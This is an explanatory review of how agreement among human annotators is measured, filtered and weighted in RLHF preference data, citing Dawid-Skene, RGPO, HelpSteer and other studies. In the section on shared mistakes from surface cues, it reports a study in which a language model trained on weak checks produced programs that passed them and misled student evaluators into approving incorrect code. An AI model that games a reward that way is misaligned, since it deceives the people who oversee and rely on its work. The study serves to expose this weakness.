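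Filtering can fail even as a way to remove errors. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and excluding annotators with low agreement did not help. This is probably because a label that is right 70% of the time still carries information, and training can average out errors over many pairs.

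Other results are more favourable to filtering. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automated ways of cleaning preference data, which find suspect data using AI judges, reward models or rules of thumb rather than disagreement between annotators. One of the most successful methods removed a pair if more than half of six reward models contradicted its label. On a safety dataset, this raised the average score of the trained model's responses from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing the suspect labels lowered it to 3.2. Removal beat reversal with this method on all four datasets, perhaps because many of the suspect pairs were too close to have a right label.

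However, removing only the pairs on which all six reward models contradicted the label lowered the score on the safety dataset to 3.3. The scores came from another reward model, so some of the gains may reflect biases that reward models share.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A developer could give accurate annotators more weight, and can estimate their accuracy without knowing the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to do this for patient records that contain errors and have no known true answers. The method starts with provisional answers, uses them to estimate each person's error rates, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats until the estimates settle.

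The five preference pairs from the alpha example can show one round. The share of votes for A serves as the starting probability that A is right:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | A | A | B | B | A |
| Second annotator | A | A | B | B | B |
| Third annotator | A | B | B | – | B |
| Probability of A at the start | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
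| Probability of A after one round | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2, so A is right for an estimated 2 of the 5 pairs, or 40%. The second annotator chose A on pairs 1 and 2, whose probabilities add up to 1.67. That annotator's estimated chance of saying A when A is right is therefore 1.67/2 = 0.83. The same calculation for each annotator and answer gives these rates:

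| | Says A when A is right | Says B when B is right |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Second annotator | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Third annotator | 0.50 | 1.00 |

To update a pair, multiply the overall frequency of each answer by the probability that the annotators would vote as they did if that answer were right. The votes on pair 2 were A, A and B:

A is right: 0.40 × 1.00 × 0.83 × 0.50 = 0.167

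B is right: 0.60 × 0.33 × 0.11 × 1.00 = 0.022

The new probability of A is 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.022) = 0.88. A second round raises it to 0.96 and lowers the probability of A on pair 5 to 0.08. Further rounds come closer to treating the second annotator as infallible, because that person was never outvoted, but five pairs are far too few to justify such confidence.

With more data, the method can overrule a majority. Suppose it has estimated that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If the accurate annotator chooses A, the other two choose B, and each answer is correct equally often overall, the probability that A is correct is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.89.

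*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid-Skene in a simulation with known answers. Two of the 12 simulated annotators were adversarial, meaning they were wrong more often than chance. With five votes per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the answers, a simpler reliability-weighted vote 88.1%, and Dawid-Skene 94.4%. The benefit over majority voting depended on how bad the worst annotators were. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, Dawid-Skene's lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points, and the weighted vote was no better than majority voting.

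An extension called GLAD also accounts for item difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the probability of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is higher for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. GLAD can therefore attribute a split vote to a hard item rather than to poor annotators.

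Both methods still assume one right answer per item, so they can rate an annotator with unusual taste as careless, just as the adjusted Bradley-Terry formula does. Liu and colleagues raise a related problem with using one reliability number per person, because an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts Dawid-Skene to language models as Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO estimates whether the true answer for each pair is A, B or a tie, and removes the pairs it estimates to be ties. It estimates each annotator's chance of being right for each of the three possible true answers, and the average of these chances is the annotator's reliability.

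RGPO then gives each remaining pair a training weight that depends on how far reliable annotators agreed:

s = 1 − H

weight = ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

H is the entropy of the votes for A and B, with each vote weighted by the annotator's reliability. Tanh is an S-shaped function, and λ, normally 1, controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. A unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair 0.50, more than half as much. The weight multiplies the pair's loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) or one of two related methods, SimPO and IPO. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

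Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets with two small language models. It improved 32 of 36 benchmark scores, and 15 of these improvements were statistically significant. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. The largest gains came with SimPO, but some of them only offset losses that SimPO had caused. On HelpSteer2, SimPO reduced Llama's uncorrected win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back to 25.6%.

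Most of the DPO gain came from the new labels. The corrected win rate was 37.5% with the new labels and no training weights, but 35.8% with the weights and ordinary labels. RGPO labelled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary pooling, so it trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from removing contested pairs. Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a filter based on annotators' own confidence, which reached 36.1%, but that filter removed only 4% of the judgements. A filter that removed as many pairs as RGPO would have been a better comparison.

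When Huang and colleagues went further and used s itself as the weight, the remaining contested pairs had almost no influence and evenly split pairs had none. The win rate fell to 35.5%, about the same as plain DPO. They attribute the drop to a weaker and less stable training signal.

The reliability scores have weaknesses too. In MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 does not identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues substituted each judgement's position in the list, which they acknowledge may add noise.

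In one of their examples, all the annotators agreed on which explanation of a fractal was better, so the pair received a high weight. In another, about a dispute between fictional kingdoms, two annotators preferred one response, two preferred the other, and a fifth called it a tie. RGPO labelled one response the winner and gave the pair a low weight. Huang and colleagues regard the low weight as protection against noise, and say the estimated preference is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. But if the annotators had different tastes in fiction, the model learns less about what any of them like.

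### What one label leaves out

A single label also doesn't record whether the losing response was acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which has two defensible answers: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

Their study used 107 prompts about Malaysian topics such as religion, language and work, each with three responses written by language models. For each prompt, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked every response as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), more than one response was accepted by a majority of the three. Choosing a single winner would discard the other responses that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues call these discarded responses "hidden consensus" and argue that they reflect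 different but valid cultural viewpoints.

The 79% figure alone is weak evidence for that explanation, because participants accepted most of what they read. They marked 625 of 963 responses as acceptable, or 65%. Suppose each judgement were an independent random draw with a 65% chance of acceptance. The probability that at least two of three people accept a given response would be 3 × 0.65² − 2 × 0.65³, or about 0.72. Applying the same formula to the three responses gives a probability of about 0.80 that at least two of them have majority support. Other results are also close to what random acceptance would produce:

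| | Observed | Expected from random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses | 79% | 80% |
| Prompts with exactly one | 20% | 17% |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted responses | 21% | 18% |
| Judgements of a prompt that accepted more than one response | 70% | 72% |
| Judgements of a prompt that accepted all three | 26% | 27% |

Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance. They found no link between the number of responses a participant accepted and the share of those responses that had majority support, which ranged from 71% to 100% across participants. Random acceptance would also produce no link, because whenever one participant accepted a response, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one of the other two did too, which is enough for a majority.

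The participants probably did not answer at random, and some gave coherent written reasons for accepting a losing response. One response they praised explained the tension between the national language and the norms of private companies. These examples show that some losing responses had merit, but Chua and colleagues selected them as illustrations, so we cannot tell from them how common such responses were.

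When people may accept several responses, choosing a single winner can leave out many that a majority accepted. In the study, 232 responses across 107 prompts had majority support, and choosing one per prompt would leave out 126 of them. On 44 prompts, responses tied for most accepted, so an arbitrary rule decided the winner.

This result does not show that the participants disagreed about which response was best, because all three could have accepted two responses and still preferred the same one. It also does not show what a reward model would have learned, because Chua and colleagues did not train one. Testing their cultural explanation would require more judgements per prompt, to see whether people with similar backgrounds accept the same responses more often than chance predicts.

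## The case for agreement as a mark of quality

Rules that discard contested pairs or give less weight to unusual annotators rest on the assumption that all annotators are trying to apply the same standard. If that is true, there is a strong case for judging feedback data by agreement. Annotators who disagree cannot all be applying the standard correctly, and a developer can detect this without knowing any of the right answers.

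### Disagreement limits accuracy

If every preference pair has one right answer and two annotators disagree on 27% of pairs, as InstructGPT's did, then exactly one of them is wrong on each of those pairs. Even if both label every other pair correctly, their average error rate is half of 27%, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 86.5%, whether or not their mistakes are independent. If they agree on only 60% of pairs, the limit is 80%.

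Low agreement proves that many labels in a batch are wrong, so a developer can use it to decide when to reject the batch, even though high agreement cannot prove that the labels are right.

Scale AI, a company that sells annotation, describes annotators with high agreement as interchangeable, because an item gets similar ratings whoever judges it. Interchangeability matters most when only one person judges each pair of responses, as with most of InstructGPT's data. If annotators are not interchangeable, the label depends partly on who happened to judge the pair.

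### A cheap way to find faults

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the price of a human comparison at $2 to $5. At that price, having a second annotator compare 1,000 pairs would cost $2,000 to $5,000, which would usually be enough to estimate an agreement rate of 73% to within three percentage points. An answer key would require an expert to settle every item, which no expert could do for the goldfish poems.

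Low agreement can also help a developer find a specific fault. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At first, weighted kappa for coherence was only 0.17. During the project, the researchers and their contractor clarified points such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Two careful annotators could answer that question differently, and a manager who reviewed one annotator's work at a time might never notice.

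If the task and the coefficient stay the same, a developer can compare agreement across batches or across different ways of asking a question. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 when experts compared images directly, and 0.306 when experts rated images one at a time and the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons.

The same advantage may not hold for text. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge chatbot responses both ways. Weighted kappa was 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for comparisons derived from ratings.

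### The argument from label noise

Random mistakes make the patterns in preference data look weaker. Suppose annotators who made no mistakes would choose the response that cites a source in 60% of pairs. If mistakes are independent, 73% agreement implies that each annotator is right only 84% of the time. Those annotators would choose the response that cites a source in 56.8% of pairs. The lead over an even split falls from 10 percentage points to 6.8, so a developer needs about 2.2 times as many pairs to detect it with the same confidence.

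Mistakes in the test labels also limit measurable accuracy. If 84% of the labels are right, a perfect reward model scores 84%. One that is actually right 90% of the time scores about 77%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores about 70%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to about 7. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls an accuracy of 68–75% good, and warns that higher scores often mean the reward model has learned quirks of the annotation.

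Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, make a more formal argument from the Bradley-Terry model. If a share p of annotators would choose response A, the ideal loss for the pair counts both choices in proportion. Ordinary training records one winner and treats the choice as certain. When A is the recorded winner, the two losses differ by

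gap = (1 − p) × |r_A − r_B|

If the scores are 1 point apart, the gap is 0.05 when 95% of annotators favour A, but 0.40 when 60% do. Lin and colleagues conclude that reward models learn better from pairs with a clear winner.

Their derivation assumes that the recorded winner is always the more popular response. If the label instead comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the less popular response will win 40% of the time on pairs that divide people 60 to 40. The individual labels are noisy, but the average loss over many such pairs is correct. Contested pairs are therefore less informative than clear ones but do not necessarily bias the reward model. This fits the finding by Stiennon and colleagues that low-confidence labels were still worth including.

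Some label noise is simply error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that used two reward models to check existing preference data, keeping the labels they supported and reversing those they contradicted. In a later check, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. When the filter used a single, older reward model, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals, so the benefit of correcting labels automatically depends heavily on the reward models used.

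The noise argument is a good reason to reduce mistakes, but a weaker reason to pay for repeated judgements. In the example of the cited source, a label that is right 84% of the time is worth about 0.46 of an error-free label, because it takes 2.2 times as many to reveal the same pattern. Three judgements can then be worth very different amounts:

| Use of three judgements | Approximate value in error-free labels |
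|---|---|
| One on each of three pairs | 1.4 |
| All on one pair, with a majority vote | 0.74 |
| All on one pair, kept only if unanimous | 0.58 |

The calculation assumes that mistakes are random and independent and that there are plenty of new pairs to label. Under those conditions, a developer should repeat enough judgements to measure agreement and spend the rest of the budget on new pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead recommends having three annotators judge every pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one vote is 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs.

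### Published agreement rates

Early RLHF projects reported agreement as a percentage. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced a large set of comparisons between chatbot responses. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. InstructGPT's developers reported 73% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group who did not.

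More recent projects often report kappa. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports it both before and after filtering, which makes its dataset especially useful here.

| Data | Who was compared | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Annotators with one another | Better of two summaries | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training annotators with one another | Ranking responses | 73% |
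| InstructGPT, 2022 | Held-out annotators with one another | Ranking responses | 77% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | Better of two chatbot responses | 63% |
| Anthropic's data, judged again in 2025 | Two annotators per pair | The same, with ties allowed | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2025 | Up to five annotators per pair, before filtering | Six-step preference | Weighted kappa 0.489 |
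| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2025 | The three closest judgements, after filtering | Six-step preference | Weighted kappa 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | The three closest judgements, after filtering | Six-step preference | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 2026 | Five experts per pair | Better of two images, with ties allowed | Fleiss' kappa 0.373 |

The unfiltered figures are all modest, and none of the kappas among them would meet Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. InstructGPT's held-out annotators agreed more often than its training annotators, although only the training annotators had passed a screening test. Screening therefore does not guarantee higher agreement, although the two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty.

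### How the HelpSteer datasets reached a high kappa

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets show how a developer can use agreement as a mark of quality. Annotators for the original, *HelpSteer* (2023), took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Only one person rated each response in the dataset, so its ratings could not be checked for agreement.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI and had at least three rate each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated the response. Every rating went through at least two human reviews. Scale AI removed ratings from annotators who consistently disagreed with others or whom it considered untrustworthy. As with HelpSteer3-Preference, the researchers kept only the three closest ratings of each response. They then removed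 the samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, which were about 10% of the total.

Weighted kappa rose at each stage:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After removing contested samples | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

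The middle row combines the effects of clearer instructions with those of removing annotators and outlying ratings, so it does not show how much the annotators' work improved. In all, the project excluded about half of the ratings it collected. Kappa was also highest for the attributes whose scores varied most. The average score for coherence was 3.64 out of 4, so its low kappa may partly reflect the prevalence effect.

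The same project collected direct preferences, which became HelpSteer2-Preference. Under its guidelines, annotators were to prioritize following the prompt's instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They were to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. Such a rule can raise agreement without changing what the annotators themselves like.

Even with these guidelines, Wang and colleagues measured a kappa of only 0.489 for the raw preferences. The same filter, with its two-point limit, removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The annotators and their answers stayed the same, so the whole increase came from removing pairs.

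This kind of filter produces a high kappa even from worthless data. If three annotators choose at random from the six options, which run from −3 to 3 without zero, their kappa is 0. Of the 216 possible sets of three answers, 60 have a spread of two points or less, and in 54 of those all three annotators favour the same response. Kappa for the 60 sets is 0.83. Dropping the other six, which average to about zero, raises it to 0.86, almost the same as the published figure.

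The random annotators would lose 72% of their pairs at the first step, whereas the real ones lost 10%. A reader therefore needs to know the raw kappa, the share of data removed and how many people judged each pair. When five people choose a side, at least three must favour the same response, and any two preferences for the same response are at most two points apart. So a pair with five valid judgements can never fail this test, however much the annotators disagree.

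Dsouza and Kovatchev treat a similar increase as evidence of quality. When they removed the 13% of comparisons with the largest disagreements, weighted kappa for direction and strength of preference rose from 0.43 to 0.72. The same rule would raise kappa from 0 to 0.50 for random answers on their five-point scale, although it would remove 24% of the comparisons.

### Better annotators or better filtering

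HelpSteer2 produced a better reward model than HelpSteer, although it had fewer rated responses. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model, Llama 3 70B, on several datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of responses in which the better response is known. Accuracy was 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with the volunteer-built Open Assistant dataset, 73.9% with Anthropic's comparisons, and 66.1% with HelpSteer.

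Higher agreement may have contributed to HelpSteer2's success, but the dataset also had more conversational prompts and responses from stronger models, so its success cannot show how much the filtering helped.

HelpSteer3-Preference kept the filtering rules but changed the annotators. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. They required relevant degrees for science and mathematics, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages, but were less strict for general tasks. Kappa after filtering was still about the same for general tasks (0.896), science and mathematics (0.894) and code (0.897).

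The reward models differed more than the kappas did. The table shows accuracy on two tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, for reward models that started from the same language model:

| Training data | Filtered kappa | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.878 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, general tasks only | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics only | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
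| HelpSteer3, code only | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The multilingual data had the lowest kappa and gave the best result on RM-Bench, while the code data had the highest kappa and gave the worst result. Wang and colleagues suspect that the code annotators rewarded comments and style, as instructed, whereas only correct code counts in the tests. The general data gave about the same results as HelpSteer2-Preference despite containing twice as many pairs. The larger gains came from adding specialist data or using the multilingual data alone, but the tasks changed along with the annotators, so this is weak evidence that the annotators' expertise caused the gains.

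### Training on high-agreement data

A better test of filtering holds the annotators and the tasks fixed. Wang and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2-Preference, training reward models on three versions of the same data:

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Three closest judgements, contested pairs removed | 93.7% |
| Three closest judgements, contested pairs kept | 92.7% |
| All judgements, contested pairs kept | 92.3% |

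Filtering helped even though it left less data, but the gain is small. With about 3,000 test pairs, random variation in each score is around half a percentage point. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each reward model to report.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, found almost no benefit. They work on Meta's chatbot characters for apps such as Instagram, and had three annotators judge which of two responses was more engaging. One training set contained only unanimous pairs. Another contained every pair, with a label from one randomly chosen annotator. They tested two kinds of reward model on both kinds of data:

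| Reward model | Test pairs | Trained on unanimous pairs | Trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each response separately | All | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Scores each response separately | Unanimous | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| Compares the two responses | All | 60.6% | 60.7% |
| Compares the two responses | Unanimous | 72.9% | 72.5% |

The training sets differed in size. If the reward models did no worse than chance on split pairs, these scores imply that at most about half of the pairs were unanimous. Each unanimous pair was therefore probably more useful than an average pair, as the noise argument predicts. But discarding the other pairs gained nothing, and finding the unanimous ones took three judgements per pair.

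Lin and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, but they selected pairs by the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, not by human agreement. As a check, they asked GPT-4 to judge a sample of pairs 12 times each. It gave the same answer every time for more than half of the pairs with the largest score differences, compared with fewer than 40% of those with the smallest.

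They then used the selected pairs from Anthropic's dataset for RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. At nearly every size, selected pairs gave a higher win rate than the same number of random pairs. The best results for each method, which came from subsets of different sizes, were:

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best selected subset |
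|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% |

Performance generally fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than 50–60% of the data. They suggest that the reward model then learned an oversimplified version of people's preferences.

The benefit also depends on the dataset. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on an AI model that evaluates other models' responses, compared pairs selected by a reward model with equally large random samples. Selection greatly improved some datasets but helped others much less. One likely reason is that some datasets contain more mistakes.

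### When the test items are filtered too

Critics can object that filtering looks good partly because developers test reward models on filtered items. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, restricting the test to unanimous pairs raised accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points with no change to the reward model. A developer who filtered both the training and the test data could easily attribute that gain to better training.

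There is still good reason to filter test items by agreement, because pairs that divide annotators do little to separate good reward models from bad ones. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, even a perfect prediction of the majority will match a randomly chosen annotator only 60% of the time, so including many such pairs makes every score look poor. Developers want a test with clear answers for factual claims, such as the boiling point of water, but for poems such a test leaves out many of the choices that users care about.

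The bigger concern is that filtered training data might help only on filtered tests. Results from Nie and colleagues slightly support this. Training on unanimous pairs changed accuracy by −0.1 and +0.4 points on unanimous test pairs, and by −1.2 and −0.1 points on all pairs. These differences are too small to settle the question. RewardBench cannot settle it either, because it uses pairs with a known winner, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem.

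*WorldPM* (2025) studied reward models trained on votes from online forums. Using reward models to filter data from the question-and-answer site Quora raised accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model recognises known winners, but only from 60.2% to 62.2% on PPE-Human, which tests whether it predicts what people prefer. Filtering data from StackExchange, a more technical site, raised accuracy by less than one point on each test.

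The win rates from Lin and colleagues partly answer the objection, because they are based on the final language model's responses rather than on filtered test labels. On ordinary test pairs, however, their reward models were similarly accurate whether trained on selected or random data. The gains appeared in GPT-4's judgments, and GPT-4 may favor the same responses as the reward model that selected the training pairs.

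Even when accuracy is measured on unfiltered judgements, it can hide differences in how well a model predicts different people. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models built to predict individual annotators' judgements of a text were more accurate for annotators who agreed more with others. Having more judgements from a person made no significant difference. The paper advises dataset creators who want accurate models to improve their guidelines to raise agreement. It also warns that existing methods tend to favour people with popular opinions.

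## How annotators can agree and still be wrong

Majority voting removes mistakes only on items that most annotators get right. On some questions most people make the same mistake, so the majority label is wrong and the annotators who avoided the mistake appear unreliable.

Surge AI, a company that supplies annotators, uses a logic problem to show how annotators can agree on a wrong answer. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is somebody married looking at somebody unmarried? The options are yes, no and "cannot be determined". According to Surge, 80% of people choose "cannot be determined", presumably because the problem leaves out whether Anne is married. The correct answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

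If five annotators each have an 80% chance of choosing the same wrong answer, the chance that at least three of them choose it is

P(majority wrong) = 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

A single annotator would be wrong 80% of the time, a majority vote of three 90% and a majority vote of nine 98%, so adding annotators makes the label more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is no, but only 20% of people would say so. If everyone else answers yes, two randomly chosen annotators will agree 68% of the time, the same rate as if 80% of people were right. The agreement rate therefore can't show whether the majority is wrong. Annotators are unlikely to be wrong about most of a dataset, but they could be wrong about most of a small group of hard items within it.

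When most annotators make the same mistake, screening them by agreement can remove the best ones. Suppose a batch has 90 easy questions that everyone gets right and 10 like the problem about Anne. Someone who answers all 100 correctly will match the majority of five other annotators on about 91. Someone who gives the common wrong answer to all ten hard questions will match the majority on about 99. Dawid-Skene can also underrate the best annotators, because its first estimate of the right answers comes from the votes.

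Surge has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative to quality control based on agreement, and its article ends with an invitation to book a call. The article gives no source for the 80% figure, and a trick question is weak evidence of how often annotators share a mistake in ordinary feedback data. Surge accepts that agreement works for simple tasks with a clear answer, such as spotting particular swear words. Its chief executive, Edwin Chen, has extended the criticism to mathematics and poetry on a podcast from Weights & Biases, a software company. Differences in taste complicate the question for poetry, but the arithmetic above applies to any item that most people get wrong.

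### Shared mistakes from surface cues

Checking facts takes effort, so annotators may rely on a quicker cue, such as how confident a response sounds. If they all rely on the same cue, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by instructing language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive responses. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers marked more in the cautious ones.

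Measuring agreement would not have exposed the problem. In another part of the study, crowdworkers judging whether responses were factual agreed with an AC1 of 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. A separate group's ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, so a reward model trained on such ratings might learn to favour a confident tone. The correlation does not show which caused the other, since good responses may also sound more assertive.

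Tone is a poor guide to accuracy in newer models too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged answers were wrong, but 75% of all wrong answers contained no hedge, so an annotator who looked for hedges would miss most of the errors. Hedging can also make people reject correct information. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted an AI partner's correct turns 87% of the time when they were unhedged and 49% of the time when they were hedged, although this comparison covers only 13 turns.

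In a larger experiment, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025, *Critical or Compliant?*) varied the tone of AI explanations while keeping the content the same. Each of 800 people saw one explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short scenario. Most of the explanations contained a planted error. People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.

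Those rates appear to include explanations without errors. They average 46%, whereas people flagged an average of 58% of the flawed explanations. A confident tone may therefore work partly by reducing false alarms, although Park and colleagues report that its effect was strongest for one type of real error, a missing step in the reasoning.

Only 39% of people noticed a missing step, while 69% noticed a contradiction. If all errors of the same type were equally hard to spot and people judged independently, a majority vote of five people would miss 69% of missing steps, more than the 61% that one person misses. It would miss 18% of contradictions, compared with 31% for one person. Voting therefore helps with the errors that people already tend to catch.

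Adding AI judges may not help with the others. The six models that Park and colleagues tested were also worst at detecting missing steps, catching 30–68% of them. Prompting the models specifically to look for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but they then reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared agreement with accuracy directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave students with programming experience ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model was correct. The students' judgements correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness. If correctness were the only thing linking two students' judgements, their correlation would be about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The rest must come from something else the students shared. Their method is a likely source,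 since they typically wrote two or three simple tests and accepted programs that passed.

Citations are another possible cue. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed votes by users who compared answers from AI search tools. In a Bradley-Terry model of the votes, irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.273) as citations that supported the text (0.285). This is only a correlation, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways.

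Not everyone responds to citations this way. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions and found that the researchers preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and found that the researchers slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, other things being equal. Annotators from one background can therefore share a bias that another group lacks, and measuring agreement within either group would not reveal it.

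### When annotators gain by matching others

Developers need some check on annotators' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) warns that unmonitored annotators will give random answers to save effort. But if pay or future work depends on agreement, annotators have a reason to give the answer they expect from others instead of their own.

Suppose an annotator solves the problem about Anne but expects 80% of people to get it wrong. If the job pays $1 for matching a randomly chosen colleague, the right answer earns 20 cents on average and the wrong one earns 80 cents. An annotator who prefers the looser goldfish poem but expects most people to like couplets would also earn more by choosing the couplets. If everyone reasoned this way, annotators whose own views were split six to four would all give the same answer.

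Annotators could also match each other without reading anything, for example by always choosing the longer response. Surge describes annotators who share an office and know that agreement determines their scores, and says this encourages them to discuss tasks and coordinate their answers. It gives no data on how common this is. Companies create an incentive to match when they remove people who often disagree with others, as Scale AI did for HelpSteer2, but that does not show that annotators acted on it.

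Even when everyone is honest, detailed guidelines can raise agreement by replacing the quality developers want with a feature that is easy to check. Two people who disagree about which poem about a goldfish is better will usually agree about which has more rhymes. The notes for Chen's podcast give "Not checkboxes" as the answer to what makes a great poem.

Wen and colleagues rewarded such a feature in training. To imitate students' simple checks, they gave a language model a reward whenever its program passed the two simplest available tests. Any two people applying that rule would agree perfectly. After training, students approved 14 percentage points more of the model's programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed, and the students' error rate rose from 31% to 46%. The model was small by current standards, but a stronger one could presumably exploit a weak check too.

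A precise guideline can still be the right choice. If a developer wants short answers, telling annotators to prefer the shorter response will improve both agreement and validity. A precise guideline causes harm when the feature it tells annotators to judge is only a proxy for what the developer wants, as when annotators count citations to judge whether an answer is well supported.

### Rewarding honest minority answers

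One way to stop popular mistakes from winning is to ask annotators both what they think the answer is and how they expect others to answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

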